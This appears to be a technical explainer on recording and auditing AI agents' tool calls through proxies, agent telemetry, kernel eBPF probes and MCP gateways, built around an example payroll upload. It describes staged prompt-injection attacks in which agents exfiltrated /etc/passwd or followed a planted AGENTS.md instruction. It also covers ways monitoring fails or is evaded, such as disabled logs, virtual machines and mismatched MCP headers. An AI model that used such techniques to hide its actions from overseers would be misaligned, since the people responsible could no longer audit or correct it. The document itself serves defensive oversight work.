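| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
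| Agent | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Not an agent | 1,980 | 97,020 | 99,000 |
| Total | 2,930 | 97,070 | 100,000 |

Only 950 of the 2,930 flags are correct, and the rest are for people who weren't using an agent. Precision is 32%, and F1 is only 0.48. If half of the connections had come from agents, the same classifier would have had a precision of 98%. Accuracy would be even more misleading, because a classifier that never flagged anything would be right 99% of the time.

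To reach 90% precision at the original 1%, the company would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 2% to about 0.1%. Waiting for several flags from the same computer may not help much, since a harmless program that triggers one false alarm is likely to trigger more.

It is better to filter the connections with the proxy log first. Suppose 5,000 of them go to known model providers, including all 1,000 from agents. Run on only those 5,000, the classifier would produce 950 correct flags and 80 false ones, a precision of 92%. That figure is optimistic, because chatbot traffic resembles agent traffic more closely than ordinary web browsing does, and some agents reach their models through relays that aren't on any list. Most of the improvement comes from the host names, which the proxy already records.

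### Using the results in an audit

For the payroll upload, the best that such a system could add to the log might be this illustrative entry:

```
time=2026-12-01T15:20:03Z client=10.0.4.17
host=api.model.example
estimate="agent using tools" score=0.93
```

The entry has no file name, destination or tool arguments, and it identifies a computer but not the user responsible. The type of event is only an estimate. If the clerk denied using an agent, the company couldn't settle the matter from the entry. Traffic analysis therefore can't serve as an audit trail, but it can help an investigator decide where to look.

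The company's proxy can't log connections made by tools that run on the model provider's servers. A pause partway through the model's reply may suggest that such a tool was running, but it wouldn't show what the tool did.

The same data can reveal private matters that don't concern the company. Zhang and colleagues guessed which of 12 occupational groups people belonged to from the mix of agents they used. The correct group was among the top three guesses for 73.9% of simulated users in jobs with high exposure to language models, and for 69.1% of 49 real participants. An employer already knows its employees' occupations, but Zhang and colleagues warn that repeated use of a diagnostic agent could reveal a medical condition.

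A company that decrypts web traffic can exempt health sites by name, but a classifier that uses packet sizes and timing would have to infer that a question to a general chatbot is about health before it could exclude the question. Employees may not know about this monitoring, let alone have agreed to it, because a sensor at the network edge needs no certificate or software on their computers.

A company that still wants to use traffic analysis should use the classifier only to detect agents and discard any guess it makes about the topic. Before acting on a flag, the company should also check the computer that produced the traffic. Software on that computer, such as Canale and Soulis's Agent Detector, can identify which program opened the connection.

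## Recording on the machine where the agent runs

A sensor on the network receives only ciphertext, so its records support only guesses about what an agent is doing. The same data exists as plaintext on the endpoint. The agent program composes a request to the model in memory and passes it to a TLS library, which encrypts it before it leaves the computer. When the reply arrives, the library decrypts it and returns readable text, including any tool call. In an SFTP upload, payroll.csv is likewise readable on the clerk's disk, and the sftp program opens it before it is encrypted.

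A company can have the agent program log its own tool calls, or install separate software that watches the program from outside.

### The agent program's own log

Suppose the clerk's agent is Claude Code. It can export events through OpenTelemetry, an open standard for sending logs and measurements to a server that collects them. According to Anthropic, Claude Code writes a "tool_decision" event when a user or a rule accepts or rejects a tool call, and a "tool_result" event when the tool finishes. For an upload with the sftp command, the result event might include these fields (the values are illustrative and the layout simplified):

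```
event=claude_code.tool_result
event.timestamp=2026-12-01T15:20:09Z
user.email=clerk@company.example
prompt.id=5b1e...  tool_use_id=toolu_01...
tool_name=Bash  success=true  duration_ms=2140
decision_source=user_temporary
full_command="echo 'put payroll.csv /incoming/' |
  sftp -b - acme-payroll@files.partner.example"
```

This is close to the old FTP entry, but it also records that an agent ran the command, which neither a proxy nor an SFTP server could record. The decision_source field shows how the call got permission: "user_temporary" means the clerk approved it at a prompt, and "config" means a rule or an earlier approval let it through without asking. The prompt.id field links the call to the clerk's original request. If the clerk rejects a call, the log contains a decision event but no result event.

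The entry doesn't give the size of payroll.csv. Claude Code records the sizes of the tool's input and result, but the file's 2,000,000 bytes pass through sftp and aren't counted in either.

Most of this detail is off by default. Someone has to turn on the export, and a separate setting adds commands and arguments. Without that setting, a call to a user-installed MCP server appears only as "mcp_tool". The event includes the clerk's e-mail address if the clerk signed in with a Claude account. If Claude Code uses a plain API key, the event identifies only the installation and the session, and the company has to add the clerk's name itself. Niemi notes that Cowork, another Anthropic agent, includes full detail when an administrator configures its log centrally.

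OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines a common format for tool calls, with fields for the tool's name, the call's identifier and the type of any error. Arguments and results are optional and carry a warning that they may contain sensitive information. Claude Code uses its own field names, so a company with several kinds of agent has to translate between formats. The common format may also change, since the conventions were still marked as in development in May 2026 (Greptime, 2026).

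Claude Code also supports hooks, which are commands it runs at set points, such as before each tool call. A hook receives the same tool_use_id that appears in the log, so a company can match its own records to the exported events. For example, a hook could record the size of payroll.csv and a hash of its contents before the upload. The company could later use the hash to check whether the uploaded file was actually a customer database renamed payroll.csv.

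Claude Code saves a transcript of each session on the computer's disk. By default, it deletes transcripts after 30 days, too soon for a yearly payroll audit. The transcript format is internal and can change with any release, so software that reads it may stop working after an update.

### Why that log is weak evidence

The agent's commands run with the clerk's privileges, and the transcripts are in the clerk's home folder, so the clerk, the agent or malware could alter them. Exporting each event to another machine protects the events already sent, but it doesn't guarantee that the program will send the next one. A developer's settings, or those in a code repository that the agent opens, can switch off the event log. An administrator can prevent both by locking the relevant options centrally.

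The log can also be incomplete when nobody has tampered with it. In *Mind the Gap*, Holmwood (2026) ran Claude Code on Windows and compared its exported events with the operating system's record of every program that started. In one run, 26 program starts by Claude Code itself were missing from the exported log. They included Git commands, registry queries and a search for other editors and agents on the computer. These were housekeeping rather than tool calls chosen by the model, and Holmwood accepts that it may be wrong to treat the two alike, but an auditor who relied on the exported log would not know about them.

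Holmwood also found that the log contains the command as the model wrote it, before the shell fills in any variables. In one test, the log recorded a variable for the computer's name, while the operating system recorded the actual name. If the agent ran `put $REPORT /incoming/`, the log would contain `$REPORT`, and the auditor would have to find out which file that was.

If an MCP server replies that it uploaded payroll.csv, Claude Code records a success, whatever the server actually did.

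### Watching from the kernel

Software outside the agent can check these claims. To open a file, start another program or use the network, a program must ask the kernel, the core of the operating system, through a request called a system call. On Linux, an administrator can load small programs called eBPF programs into the kernel, which runs them whenever a chosen event occurs. The kernel accepts an eBPF program only after checking that it will finish and that it uses only memory it may access. An eBPF program can also attach to a function in an ordinary program or library. Either kind is usually called a probe.

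Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AgentSight*, use probes to connect what a model asks for with what the computer then does. Their tool, AgentSight, works as follows:

1. A probe on SSL_write, the function that programs call to send data through OpenSSL, a common TLS library, copies the text before encryption. This captures prompts and the tool results that go back to the model.
2. A probe on SSL_read, the matching function for receiving data, copies the text after decryption. This captures the model's replies and tool calls. AgentSight joins up replies that arrive in pieces.
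3. Other probes record when a process starts a program, opens a file or connects to a network address. A filter in the kernel discards events from any process that isn't the agent or one of its descendants.
4. A separate program matches the tool calls to the events that followed them.

Unlike an intercepting proxy, AgentSight leaves the TLS session intact. The company doesn't have to install a certificate authority, and the agent still checks the real server's certificate. Certificate pinning, client certificates and Encrypted Client Hello don't interfere with the recording.

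The matching is necessary because the kernel knows nothing about tool calls and doesn't record their identifiers. For the payroll upload, AgentSight might collect these events, with illustrative times in milliseconds:

```
  0  SSL_read  agent: reply contains the tool call
 40  execve    sh -c "echo 'put payroll.csv ...' | sftp ..."
 50  execve    sftp -b - acme-payroll@files.partner.example
 60  execve    ssh ... files.partner.example ...
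 90  connect   ssh: 203.0.113.20, port 22
720  openat2   sftp: /home/clerk/payroll.csv
```

AgentSight matches system events to the model's replies in three ways. It follows the process tree, in which the agent started the shell, the shell started sftp, and sftp started ssh. It looks for events within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds after a reply. It also searches the reply for file names, web addresses and commands that reappear in the system calls.

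Any one of these could mislead on its own. A backup program might open payroll.csv within the same half-second, but it wouldn't belong to the agent's process tree. In the example, sftp opens the file after 720 milliseconds because it has to log in first, so the event falls outside the time window, but the process tree and the file name still connect the event to the tool call.

Zheng and colleagues timed Claude Code on three programming tasks, running each task three times with AgentSight and three times without. The tasks took 3.4%, 4.9% and 0.4% longer with AgentSight, an average of 2.9%. Three runs are few for measuring such small differences, because the model's response time varies, but the slowdown is clearly modest.

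They also staged an attack by asking an agent to download and build a software project whose instructions led to a web page with a hidden command. The agent followed the command and sent /etc/passwd, the computer's list of user accounts, to an outside server. AgentSight recorded 521 events and merged them into 37, covering everything from the web page to the outgoing connection. A second language model then analyzed the merged record and flagged the agent's actions as inconsistent with its task.

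A single staged attack doesn't show how often the second model would raise false alarms during ordinary work. The merged record is more useful for an audit than the model's verdict, because it connects an instruction to a file and a destination. If someone hid a similar instruction in a document and the clerk's agent sent payroll.csv to a stranger, the company could trace the transfer back to the document.

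### Effects that come days later

Now suppose the clerk asks the agent to send the payroll at the end of every month. The agent writes a script called monthly_upload.sh and schedules it with cron, a Linux service that starts programs at set times. When cron runs the script weeks later, AgentSight can't connect the upload to the clerk's request, because cron isn't a descendant of the agent's process and the model's reply came long before the upload.

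Bao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLoupe*, deal with this by attaching labels to files and connections. When their probes capture a new prompt to a model, the kernel gives it a number and labels the part of the agent program that sent it. The label then spreads by fixed rules:

- A process passes its label to any process that it starts.
- When a labelled process writes to a file, the file gets the label.
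- A process that later opens or runs the file takes the label from it.
- When a labelled process connects to a network address or sends data, the connection gets the label.

In the payroll example, monthly_upload.sh would keep the number of the clerk's request as its label. When cron started a shell to run the script, the shell would take on that label, and the shell or its descendants would pass it to the connection to files.partner.example. AgentLoupe would then list the upload under the original request without comparing times or text.

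Each independent prompt starts a new label, because otherwise everything the agent did would eventually merge into one record. If a new prompt arrives in a process that already has a label, AgentLoupe records the connection between the two labels.

The extra work costs more time. Bao and colleagues ran AgentSight on the same computer for comparison and averaged five runs of each task:

| Task | AgentSight, 2025 test | AgentSight, 2026 test | AgentLoupe |
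|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding a code repository | 3.4% | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| Writing code | 4.9% | 2.5% | 8.0% |
| Compiling a program | 0.4% | 1.7% | 7.7% |

The 2025 figures come from a different computer and somewhat different tasks. On the 2026 computer, spreading the labels caused most of AgentLoupe's overhead in the compiling task, which opens and writes many files.

Bao and colleagues demonstrated the method in two cases. In one, an agent scheduled a script that later gave an attacker remote control of the computer. AgentLoupe recorded 165 log entries and traced the attacker's connection to the request that had produced the script. In the other, an agent wrote a malicious instruction into AGENTS.md, a file that agents read for guidance, and an agent in a separate session later followed it. AgentLoupe recorded 126 entries and linked the two sessions through the file.

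Neither case shows how often the labels are wrong, and Bao and colleagues say they have not measured the rates of false or missed links. False links seem likely in some common situations. For example, a cloud-storage program that uploads one labelled file may keep the label while it uploads the clerk's holiday photographs. AgentLoupe lets administrators set labels to expire, but a short expiry would remove the label before a monthly job ran. AgentLoupe also keeps the labels in kernel memory, which a restart clears, and Bao and colleagues do not describe saving them to disk. A laptop that restarted before the end of the month might lose the link to the clerk's request.

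### What an endpoint records on each route

The TLS probes capture nothing from the SFTP session itself. *sslsniff(8)*, the manual for a similar tool (Lopez and Drayton, 2016), describes probes that attach to a TLS library and record the data passing through it. OpenSSH's programs encrypt with SSH instead and never call SSL_read or SSL_write, so the probes have nothing to copy. The kernel probes can still record the command line, the opening of payroll.csv and the connection to port 22.

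In the example, `put payroll.csv` appears in the shell's command line but not in sftp's, because sftp reads its instructions from the shell. A log that kept only sftp's command line would include the partner's name but not the file's.

The kernel events also don't show whether the partner's server accepted the file. The agent program normally reports sftp's exit code to the model in its next request, and the probe on SSL_write captures it. An exit code of 0 is good evidence that the upload succeeded, though it comes from the sftp client rather than the partner's server.

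A more specialised probe could recover the SFTP messages. OpenSSH's sftp program passes its OPEN and WRITE messages unencrypted to a separate ssh program on the same computer, which encrypts them. A probe that captured the data passing between the two programs could record the file's remote path, the number of bytes and the server's replies. Neither AgentSight nor AgentLoupe describes doing this. The same technique could capture requests to a local MCP server, which also pass between two programs as plain text.

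Across the four routes that a tool call can take, the endpoint could record the following:

| How the agent sends the file | Conversation with the model, from TLS probes | Other evidence on the clerk's computer |
|---|---|---|
| sftp in a shell | Command and reported result | Command line, file opened, connection to the partner |
| Local MCP server | Tool name, arguments and reported result | Files the server opens and connections it makes |
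| Remote MCP server | Tool name, arguments and reported result | Request and upload to the MCP server; nothing about its connection to the partner |
| Tool run by the model provider | Whatever the provider includes in its reply | The file opened and sent to the provider, if the clerk attaches it |

The endpoint gives the fullest record when a local program makes the transfer. The agent starts a local MCP server as a process, so AgentSight can link the server's file access and connections to the agent. If the server copies payroll.csv into a folder that a cloud-storage program synchronises, AgentLoupe's labels should in principle follow the copy to that program.

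A probe on the clerk's computer cannot record a connection that a remote MCP server or a model provider opens to the partner, but the agent's log may help the company find the matching record elsewhere. If its optional tracing feature is on, Claude Code adds a trace number to requests it sends to remote MCP servers. A vendor that logs this number can help the company match the vendor's record to the agent's log.

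Self-logging also works for some agents that run entirely elsewhere. Claude Code can run in a cloud environment hosted by Anthropic, and a company can set that environment to export the same events. Probes on the company's laptops would record none of this activity because the agent doesn't run there.

### Finding agents that send no log

All these methods work only if the company knows that an agent is present. An employee can write a simple agent in a few dozen lines of Python, and it will have no installer, product name or log. Canale and Soulis built Agent Detector to find such programs on Windows computers.

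They first considered looking for suspicious behaviour, such as a program that keeps an encrypted connection open while it runs shell commands. This is difficult because every agent could have a "behavioural twin", the same program talking to a service that isn't a language model. For example, one script might send requests to a model and run commands, while its twin runs the same commands but sends requests to a software library's website.

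Canale and Soulis write β(p) for a program's observable behaviour, meaning its processes and the number and timing of its connections. A behavioural detector uses only β(p) to decide whether program *p* is an agent. If agent *a* and ordinary program *b* behave alike, then β(*a*) = β(*b*), and the detector has to give the same answer for both, so it either misses the agent or wrongly flags the ordinary program. This argument applies only to programs whose measured behaviour is identical, so a detector could still use subtler differences between real agents and ordinary scripts, such as the rhythm of a model's streamed replies.

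Agent Detector therefore also checks which service a program contacts. It compares the addresses of open connections with model providers' known addresses and with the names Windows recently looked up. If a program is connected to a model and has started a shell, Agent Detector reports it as a probable agent. It also looks for installed agents, local models, MCP servers and settings that redirect an agent to another provider.

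Canale and Soulis tested it on one workstation with 12 synthetic agents, 3 AI components that weren't agents by themselves, and 9 harmless workloads. They repeated every test five times. The synthetic agents contacted real services with invalid keys, so they made the right connections without using a model.

Running with an ordinary user's rights, Agent Detector found all 12 agents in most runs and flagged none of the harmless workloads. It also found the 3 AI components, including an MCP server running alone. One simple behavioural rule found 9 of the agents and another found 10, but both wrongly flagged all 3 twins and a software package installation.

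Canale and Soulis acknowledge that these results make the program look better than it is. They corrected the program after some of its early failures and retested it on the same cases. They also scanned each agent within seconds of starting it, while its traces were fresh. Agent Detector found two of the agents in only three of the five runs.

A scan took 154 milliseconds, so a company can easily run one every hour, but hourly scans can miss a lot. Canale and Soulis scanned one intermittent agent 40 times at random moments while it was working and found it 15 times. When a provider shared addresses with other websites, Agent Detector could identify a connection to it for at most about five minutes after the agent looked up the provider's name. It missed an agent that ran for five seconds and one that reached its model through an unknown relay.

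Agent Detector lists the agents on a computer but doesn't record their tool calls, so it can't show that anyone sent payroll.csv. It can help find gaps in other logs. If it reports an agent on the clerk's computer and the company's collector has no events from that agent, an administrator knows to check that agent's logging.

### Limits of endpoint recording

A TLS probe works only if it is attached to the right function in the right library. OSSO's *viewing unencrypted traffic / ltrace / bpftrace* checks which libraries a common download program uses before attaching a probe, and finds two TLS libraries. Some programs include their own copy of a TLS library in the executable, so the administrator may have to find the function again after an update.

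Probes on the usual OpenSSL functions don't work for programs written in Go, according to Speedscale's *Under the Hood with Go TLS and eBPF*. In *Instrumenting Rust TLS with eBPF*, Sivko (2026) reports that his company's tool can handle Go, but that rustls, a TLS library for Rust, is harder. A company without a suitable probe for an agent can still record the files and programs the agent opens, but not the agent's conversation with the model.

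Long messages may also be incomplete. AgentLoupe captures at most about 128 KiB of each piece of data that passes through the TLS functions, and marks any record it truncates. Claude Code's own log shortens any argument over 512 characters, except shell commands.

The published tests of AgentSight and AgentLoupe all used Linux, while a payroll clerk is more likely to have a Windows computer. Windows and macOS have their own ways to record process starts and other system activity, but these don't capture the decrypted conversation. They also produce a lot of data. Holmwood recorded around 900 process events in a session with a single tool call, without recording any file access.

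A virtual machine hides an agent more thoroughly because it has its own kernel, so probes in the host's kernel don't record the agent's system calls. Canale and Soulis ran an agent in WSL 2, which runs Linux in a virtual machine on Windows, and Agent Detector never detected it. Linux containers, which isolate programs without a separate kernel, are easier to monitor because the host's kernel handles their system calls. A TLS probe would need to attach to the container's own copy of the TLS library.

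Whether the monitoring points are tamper-proof, as Zheng and colleagues describe them, depends on who has administrator rights. Loading or removing a probe normally requires those rights. If the clerk has an ordinary account, neither the clerk nor an agent running under that account should be able to switch the probes off. On a developer's computer, the user often has administrator rights, and the agent may have them too.

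Exporting entries as soon as they are written limits the damage, and the company can also treat a lack of new entries as a warning. Agent Detector writes a summary after every scan, and Canale and Soulis suggest an alert if a computer sends no summary for more than a day.

### Captured passwords and prompts

Endpoint recording doesn't need an intercepting proxy to decrypt the payroll, because the clerk's computer already holds it in plaintext. But the recording can create a second copy of the payroll in a log that more people can read.

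Shell commands are a common source of leaked passwords because people and agents sometimes write a password into the command. When detailed logging is on, Claude Code exports the full command. Another setting adds the contents of files that the agent reads, up to 60 KB each by default. If the agent opened payroll.csv to check its format, the log could contain several hundred people's salaries. Anthropic advises companies to turn on detailed logging only if their collector is approved to hold such content.

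TLS probes can collect even more. An unfiltered probe on a shared library would copy the traffic of every program that uses the library, which might include the clerk's personal e-mail or online banking. AgentSight and AgentLoupe limit collection to agents' activity, but an agent's requests still contain its access keys, the clerk's prompts and any file the clerk attaches. Both tools also send their records to a second language model for analysis. If another company runs that model, that company receives the same information.

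By contrast, Canale and Soulis's Agent Detector never reads prompts, conversations or file contents, and it removes keys and passwords from the command lines it records. It also shows employees a notice when it finds an unapproved agent. Even so, Canale and Soulis warn that its hourly findings add up to a record of when each employee works with an agent.

In the European Union, an employer needs a legal basis for such monitoring and may collect only the personal data that its purpose requires. Canale and Soulis argue that consent is rarely a suitable basis, because employees can't easily refuse their employer. They advise companies to assume they need a formal privacy risk assessment. In France, a company with at least 50 employees must also consult its works council before introducing tools that can monitor staff.

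The company doesn't need to log the clerk's full conversation to find out where payroll.csv went. It could leave prompt and file-content logging off and keep only the tool name, arguments, result, file path and destination. If it uses TLS probes, it could extract those fields on the clerk's computer and delete the rest of the captured text before sending anything to the collector. It would still have to filter passwords out of the arguments, and no filter will recognise all of them.

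## A gateway for tool calls

Endpoint recording has to work on every computer where someone runs an agent. A company can also collect tool calls in one place by sending them through an MCP gateway, a server that accepts calls from agents and forwards them to the MCP servers that carry them out. Like an SSH gateway, it reads everything it forwards, but it doesn't have to impersonate another server because agents are configured to connect to it.

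### How a call passes through the gateway

Suppose the clerk's agent uses the remote file-transfer tool at tools.vendor.example. An administrator replaces that address in the agent's settings with mcp.company.example, the address of the company's gateway. Each call then goes through these steps:

1. The agent program opens a TLS session with the gateway. The gateway has an ordinary certificate for its own name, so the company doesn't need to install a certificate authority on the clerk's computer.
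2. The gateway identifies the caller. In Cloudflare's product, the gateway answers the first request with an error that tells the agent program where to log in. The clerk signs in through the company's usual login service, and the agent program attaches a token to its later requests.
3. The gateway decrypts the request and reads the tool's name and arguments.
4. The gateway applies the company's policy. According to Google Cloud's *CEL attributes for IAM Unified Access Policies*, a rule can depend on the MCP server, the method and the tool's name. A company could let payroll staff call `upload_file` and refuse everyone else.
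5. The gateway sends the call to tools.vendor.example over a second TLS session, using a credential that the vendor accepts.
6. The gateway reads the reply, writes a log entry and returns the reply to the agent.

A gateway can offer tools from many servers at one address, and two of those servers may each have a tool called `search`. The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) suggests adding a prefix to the tool names to tell them apart. An analyst may therefore find the same call recorded as `vendor_upload_file` in the gateway's log and `upload_file` in the vendor's.

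### What the log entry should contain

As in the earlier example of a remote MCP server, the vendor's tool replies with a temporary web address for the file. Suppose the reply also contains a handle, a short label for the pending upload. After uploading the file, the agent program uses the handle in a second call that asks the server to deliver it. A good gateway log would contain two entries like these illustrative ones:

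```
time=2026-12-01T15:24:06Z duration=310ms
user=clerk@company.example agent="ExampleAgent 2.3"
server=tools.vendor.example tool=upload_file
arguments={"filename":"payroll.csv","size":2000000,
  "destination":"sftp://files.partner.example/incoming/"}
result="ready, upload=up_7f3a" is_error=false trace=7c1e...

time=2026-12-01T15:24:11Z duration=2480ms
user=clerk@company.example agent="ExampleAgent 2.3"
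server=tools.vendor.example tool=finish_upload
arguments={"upload":"up_7f3a"}
result="delivered, 2000000 bytes" is_error=false trace=7c1e...
```

The user field comes from the clerk's login. The agent field comes from the agent program, which, under the MCP revision of 28 July 2026, should include its name and version in every request. A modified program could send a false name, but the entry still shows that the request arrived through MCP rather than through the clerk's SFTP client.

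The handle and the trace identifier connect the two entries. Older versions of MCP could group calls by a session identifier, and Cloudflare's gateway and the open-source agentgateway have a log field for it. According to the Model Context Protocol's changelog (2026), the July revision removed sessions and set standard names for trace information inside a request, so the agent, the gateway and the vendor can all log the same trace identifier.

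The size in the first entry is only what the agent declared. The file went directly to the temporary address, so the gateway could not count its bytes or calculate its hash. The forward proxy's byte count for that upload can be used to roughly check the declared size. The second entry contains the vendor's report of the delivery, which only the partner's log can confirm.

A gateway also has to read the reply to record the outcome correctly. If the agent calls a tool that doesn't exist, the server returns a protocol error. If the tool runs but the partner refuses the file, the server returns an ordinary result with a field called `isError` set to true. A log that kept only the HTTP status code could record the refused file as a success.

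One upload can also produce more than one call. The vendor's server may ask the clerk to confirm the destination, and the agent then repeats the call with the answer attached and a new request number. If the connection breaks before the reply arrives, the agent has to send a new request, even though the server may already have acted on the old one. The partner could then receive the payroll twice, so the log should include both attempts.

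### What existing gateways log

Existing products record less than this by default. The table draws on agentgateway's *MCP observability*, Cloudflare's *MCP Portal Logs* and Google Cloud's *Monitor traffic through Agent Gateway*.

| Field | agentgateway | Cloudflare | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | If the administrator sets up logins | E-mail address and user ID | Access decisions are in a separate log |
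| Tool and server | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Arguments | If the administrator adds them | No field | None listed |
| Result | If the administrator adds it | Success or failure, with any error message | HTTP details only |
| Trace identifier | Yes | No field | Yes |

Tyk's *MCP Gateway Access Logs* describes a fourth product, which adds four MCP fields to its ordinary web log: the method, the kind of item requested, its name and any error code. From any of these default logs, the company could learn that someone called `upload_file` at 15:24 but not that the file was payroll.csv. In agentgateway, three extra lines of configuration add the arguments, the result and any error to the log.

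A trace records the timing of each step of a request. Traces can't replace the log because busy systems usually keep only a sample of them. Google Cloud recommends tracing 1% or 0.1% of requests in high-traffic systems. At 1%, the chance of capturing at least one of twelve monthly payroll uploads is about 11%. Google Cloud still puts a trace identifier in every request's log entry, so an analyst can match entries whether or not the system kept the full trace.

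### The headers added in July 2026

Before the July revision, every MCP call over HTTP was a POST request to the same address, and the name of the tool appeared only in the body. A gateway had to parse the JSON to tell a request for a list of tools from an upload. The revision copies some of that information into HTTP headers.

The Model Context Protocol now requires an `Mcp-Method` header on every request and an `Mcp-Name` header, containing the tool's name, on every tool call. The existing `MCP-Protocol-Version` header gives the protocol version.

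The author of a tool can choose arguments to copy as well, by marking them in the tool's definition. Here the vendor has marked the destination:

```
"filename":    {"type": "string"},
"size":        {"type": "integer"},
"destination": {"type": "string", "x-mcp-header": "Destination"}
```

An agent program that follows the revision must then add a header whose name starts with `Mcp-Param-`. Slightly shortened, the first call of the upload would look like this:

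```
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Host: mcp.company.example
Authorization: Bearer ********
MCP-Protocol-Version: 2026-07-28
Mcp-Method: tools/call
Mcp-Name: upload_file
Mcp-Param-Destination: sftp://files.partner.example/incoming/

{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 7, "method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "upload_file",
   "arguments": {"filename": "payroll.csv", "size": 2000000,
     "destination": "sftp://files.partner.example/incoming/"},
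   "_meta": {
     "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28",
     "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientInfo":
       {"name": "ExampleAgent", "version": "2.3"},
     "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": {},
     "traceparent": "00-7c1e...-01"}}}
```

A gateway that reads only the headers could record some of the fields in a useful entry:

| Field | In the request's headers? |
|---|---|
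| Person | Through the token, once the gateway has checked it |
| Agent program | No, in the body |
| Tool | Yes |
| Destination | Yes, because the vendor marked it |
| File name and size | No, in the body |
| Trace identifier | The standard MCP copy is in the body |
| Result | No, in the server's reply |

The vendor could also mark the file name. Only text, whole-number and true-or-false arguments can become headers, and they can't come from inside a list, so if a tool accepts several files in one call, their names stay in the body.

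Headers can hold only basic characters, so the agent program converts other values to Base64, a way of writing any data in plain letters and digits. A file called gehälter.csv ("salaries" in German) would appear as:

```
Mcp-Param-Filename: =?base64?Z2Vow6RsdGVyLmNzdg==?=
```

A search for the original name would miss this entry unless the gateway decoded the name first. Körbächer (2026), in *A platform team's guide to MCP 7-28*, warns that a policy rule can fail to match for the same reason. A rule that blocked uploads of gehälter.csv by name would let this upload through.

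### Who can read the headers

Because TLS encrypts the headers too, the company's forward proxy still logs only a tunnel to mcp.company.example. Only a party that terminates the TLS session, such as the gateway, an intercepting proxy or the vendor's servers, can read the headers.

A load balancer still has to decrypt a request to read its headers, which is easy to overlook because the revision's documents describe the headers as visible to "network intermediaries". SEP-2243, Model Context Protocol's original proposal for the headers, described it as a problem that load balancers had to decrypt each request and then parse its entire body. The headers remove only the need to parse the body.

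Once decrypted, headers tend to spread further than bodies, because many load balancers and monitoring systems can copy them into their logs. SEP-2243 advises tool authors not to mark passwords, keys, tokens or personal information, and to document which arguments they expose. It also notes that Base64 does not keep values confidential. If the vendor marked the file name, a name like dismissals-march.csv could end up in the logs of every machine that handled the decrypted request.

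### When the headers and the body disagree

A dishonest client could write `list_files` in the `Mcp-Name` header and `upload_file` in the body. A gateway that read only the header would log `list_files`, while the server carried out the upload. The revision therefore requires any server that processes the body to compare it with the header and reject a mismatch with HTTP status 400 and the error code -32020.

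This protects the gateway's log only if the server follows the rule. An employee who ran a private MCP server could program it to accept the mismatch, and the gateway would log a successful `list_files`. SEP-2243 applies the same requirement to any intermediary that processes the body, so a gateway that reads the whole request has to make the comparison itself, which would catch the mismatch even if the server accepted it.

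Older clients are another problem, because earlier versions of MCP don't require anyone to check a request's headers against its body. The revision recommends that a gateway with header-based rules check the version header first and reject older requests. Körbächer suggests instead sending them to a part of the gateway that reads the body. Four months after the release, old clients were still common enough that *Migrate to the MCP 2026-07-28 Spec* (Tiwari, 2026) advised operators of public servers to keep supporting them.

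Even a header that matches the body shows only what the agent asked for. `Mcp-Param-Destination`, for example, shows where the agent asked the vendor to send payroll.csv, but the vendor may have sent it elsewhere. SEP-2243 also warns that a language model or a malicious client may influence header values, so gateways must not trust them for security decisions. If a header names a customer's account, the gateway or the server has to check that the user may access it.

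*The New MCP Headers Are a Gift to Gateways*, a post by Tigera, a company that sells such a gateway, sensibly suggests that a gateway can refuse a forbidden tool based on the header alone but should read the body before allowing a sensitive call. A company keeping an audit trail needs the body in any case, because it contains the file name. The headers mainly reduce the processing needed to route calls and to limit how often agents make them.

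### What happened to MCP's own logging

The July revision of MCP deprecated an existing feature called Logging, which lets a server send messages, such as "connected to files.partner.example", to the agent program while a tool runs. Van Gent (2026), in *Deprecate Roots, Sampling, and Logging*, argued that the feature duplicated better tools and added work for everyone who wrote a client or a server. The suggested replacements are OpenTelemetry and, for local servers, the standard error stream, a text channel that programs use for diagnostic messages.

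Logging still works, but the Model Context Protocol's *Deprecated Features* (2026) allows its removal in the first revision released on or after 28 July 2027. Clients used to set a logging level once, but under the July revision they must opt in to log messages in each request. Otherwise, the server must not send any. A company that collected these messages could stop receiving them after an upgrade without noticing.

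An audit trail loses little, because the server chose what to include in its messages and the agent program could discard them. According to the documentation for the project's Python software, "Nothing in-protocol replaces it" (Model Context Protocol). The revision still recommends that agent programs log their tool use for audit purposes, but those logs would come from the program being audited.

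### Which of the four routes a gateway covers

The gateway records only the calls that reach it:

| How the agent sends the file | What the gateway can record |
|---|---|
| sftp in a shell | Nothing |
| Local MCP server | Tool, arguments and result, if the gateway starts the server |
| Remote MCP server | Tool, arguments and result, if the agent connects through the gateway |
| Tool run by the model provider | Nothing |

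A local MCP server normally exchanges messages with the agent program directly. To record them, the company has to wrap the server, which means that the gateway starts the server and the agent connects to the gateway. In agentgateway the configuration might be as short as this, with an invented server name:

```
mcp:
  port: 3000
  targets:
  - name: files
    stdio:
      cmd: npx
      args: ["file-transfer-server"]
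```

The company then has to decide where to run the gateway. On the clerk's computer, the wrapped server can open payroll.csv, but the log is first written to the machine under audit, so the company has to export it promptly. On a shared machine, the log is safer, but the server can't read the clerk's disk. In either place, the gateway records the call and the reply but not the SFTP connection that the server opens to the partner.

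Shell commands could be a large gap in a gateway's record, depending on the agent. InfoQ's *MCP Goes Stateless* describes a debate among developers over whether agents need MCP when they can run command-line programs. One participant replied that the argument against MCP assumes a developer with a shell open on a laptop, while most people use agents through phone apps and websites. If a company's agents mostly write code, a gateway will probably miss much of what they do.

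### Blocking direct connections

Even for remote servers, the gateway records a call only if the agent's settings point to the gateway, and the clerk may be able to change them. If the settings contained tools.vendor.example instead of mcp.company.example, the upload would still work and the gateway would record nothing. An agent with a shell could also send a request directly to the vendor. The company therefore has to make direct connections fail.

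It can do this with a firewall that lets only the gateway connect to tools.vendor.example. A list of permitted destinations works better than a list of forbidden ones, because anyone can set up a new MCP server. MCP has no fixed host name or web path, as Cloudflare points out, so a direct connection can look like any other encrypted web request.

The company can also keep the vendor's credentials on the gateway and not give them to employees. A direct connection to the vendor then fails even from a laptop on a home network, where the company's firewall has no effect. An employee can still open a personal account with the vendor or use a different vendor.

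A company that already intercepts TLS can search the decrypted traffic for MCP. According to PPC Land (2026), Cloudflare released a detector in August 2026 that labels MCP requests and distinguishes those sent through its gateway from direct connections, which an administrator can block. The detector works only on requests that Cloudflare has decrypted, so it misses the same traffic as any intercepting proxy.

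### When every call comes from the same account

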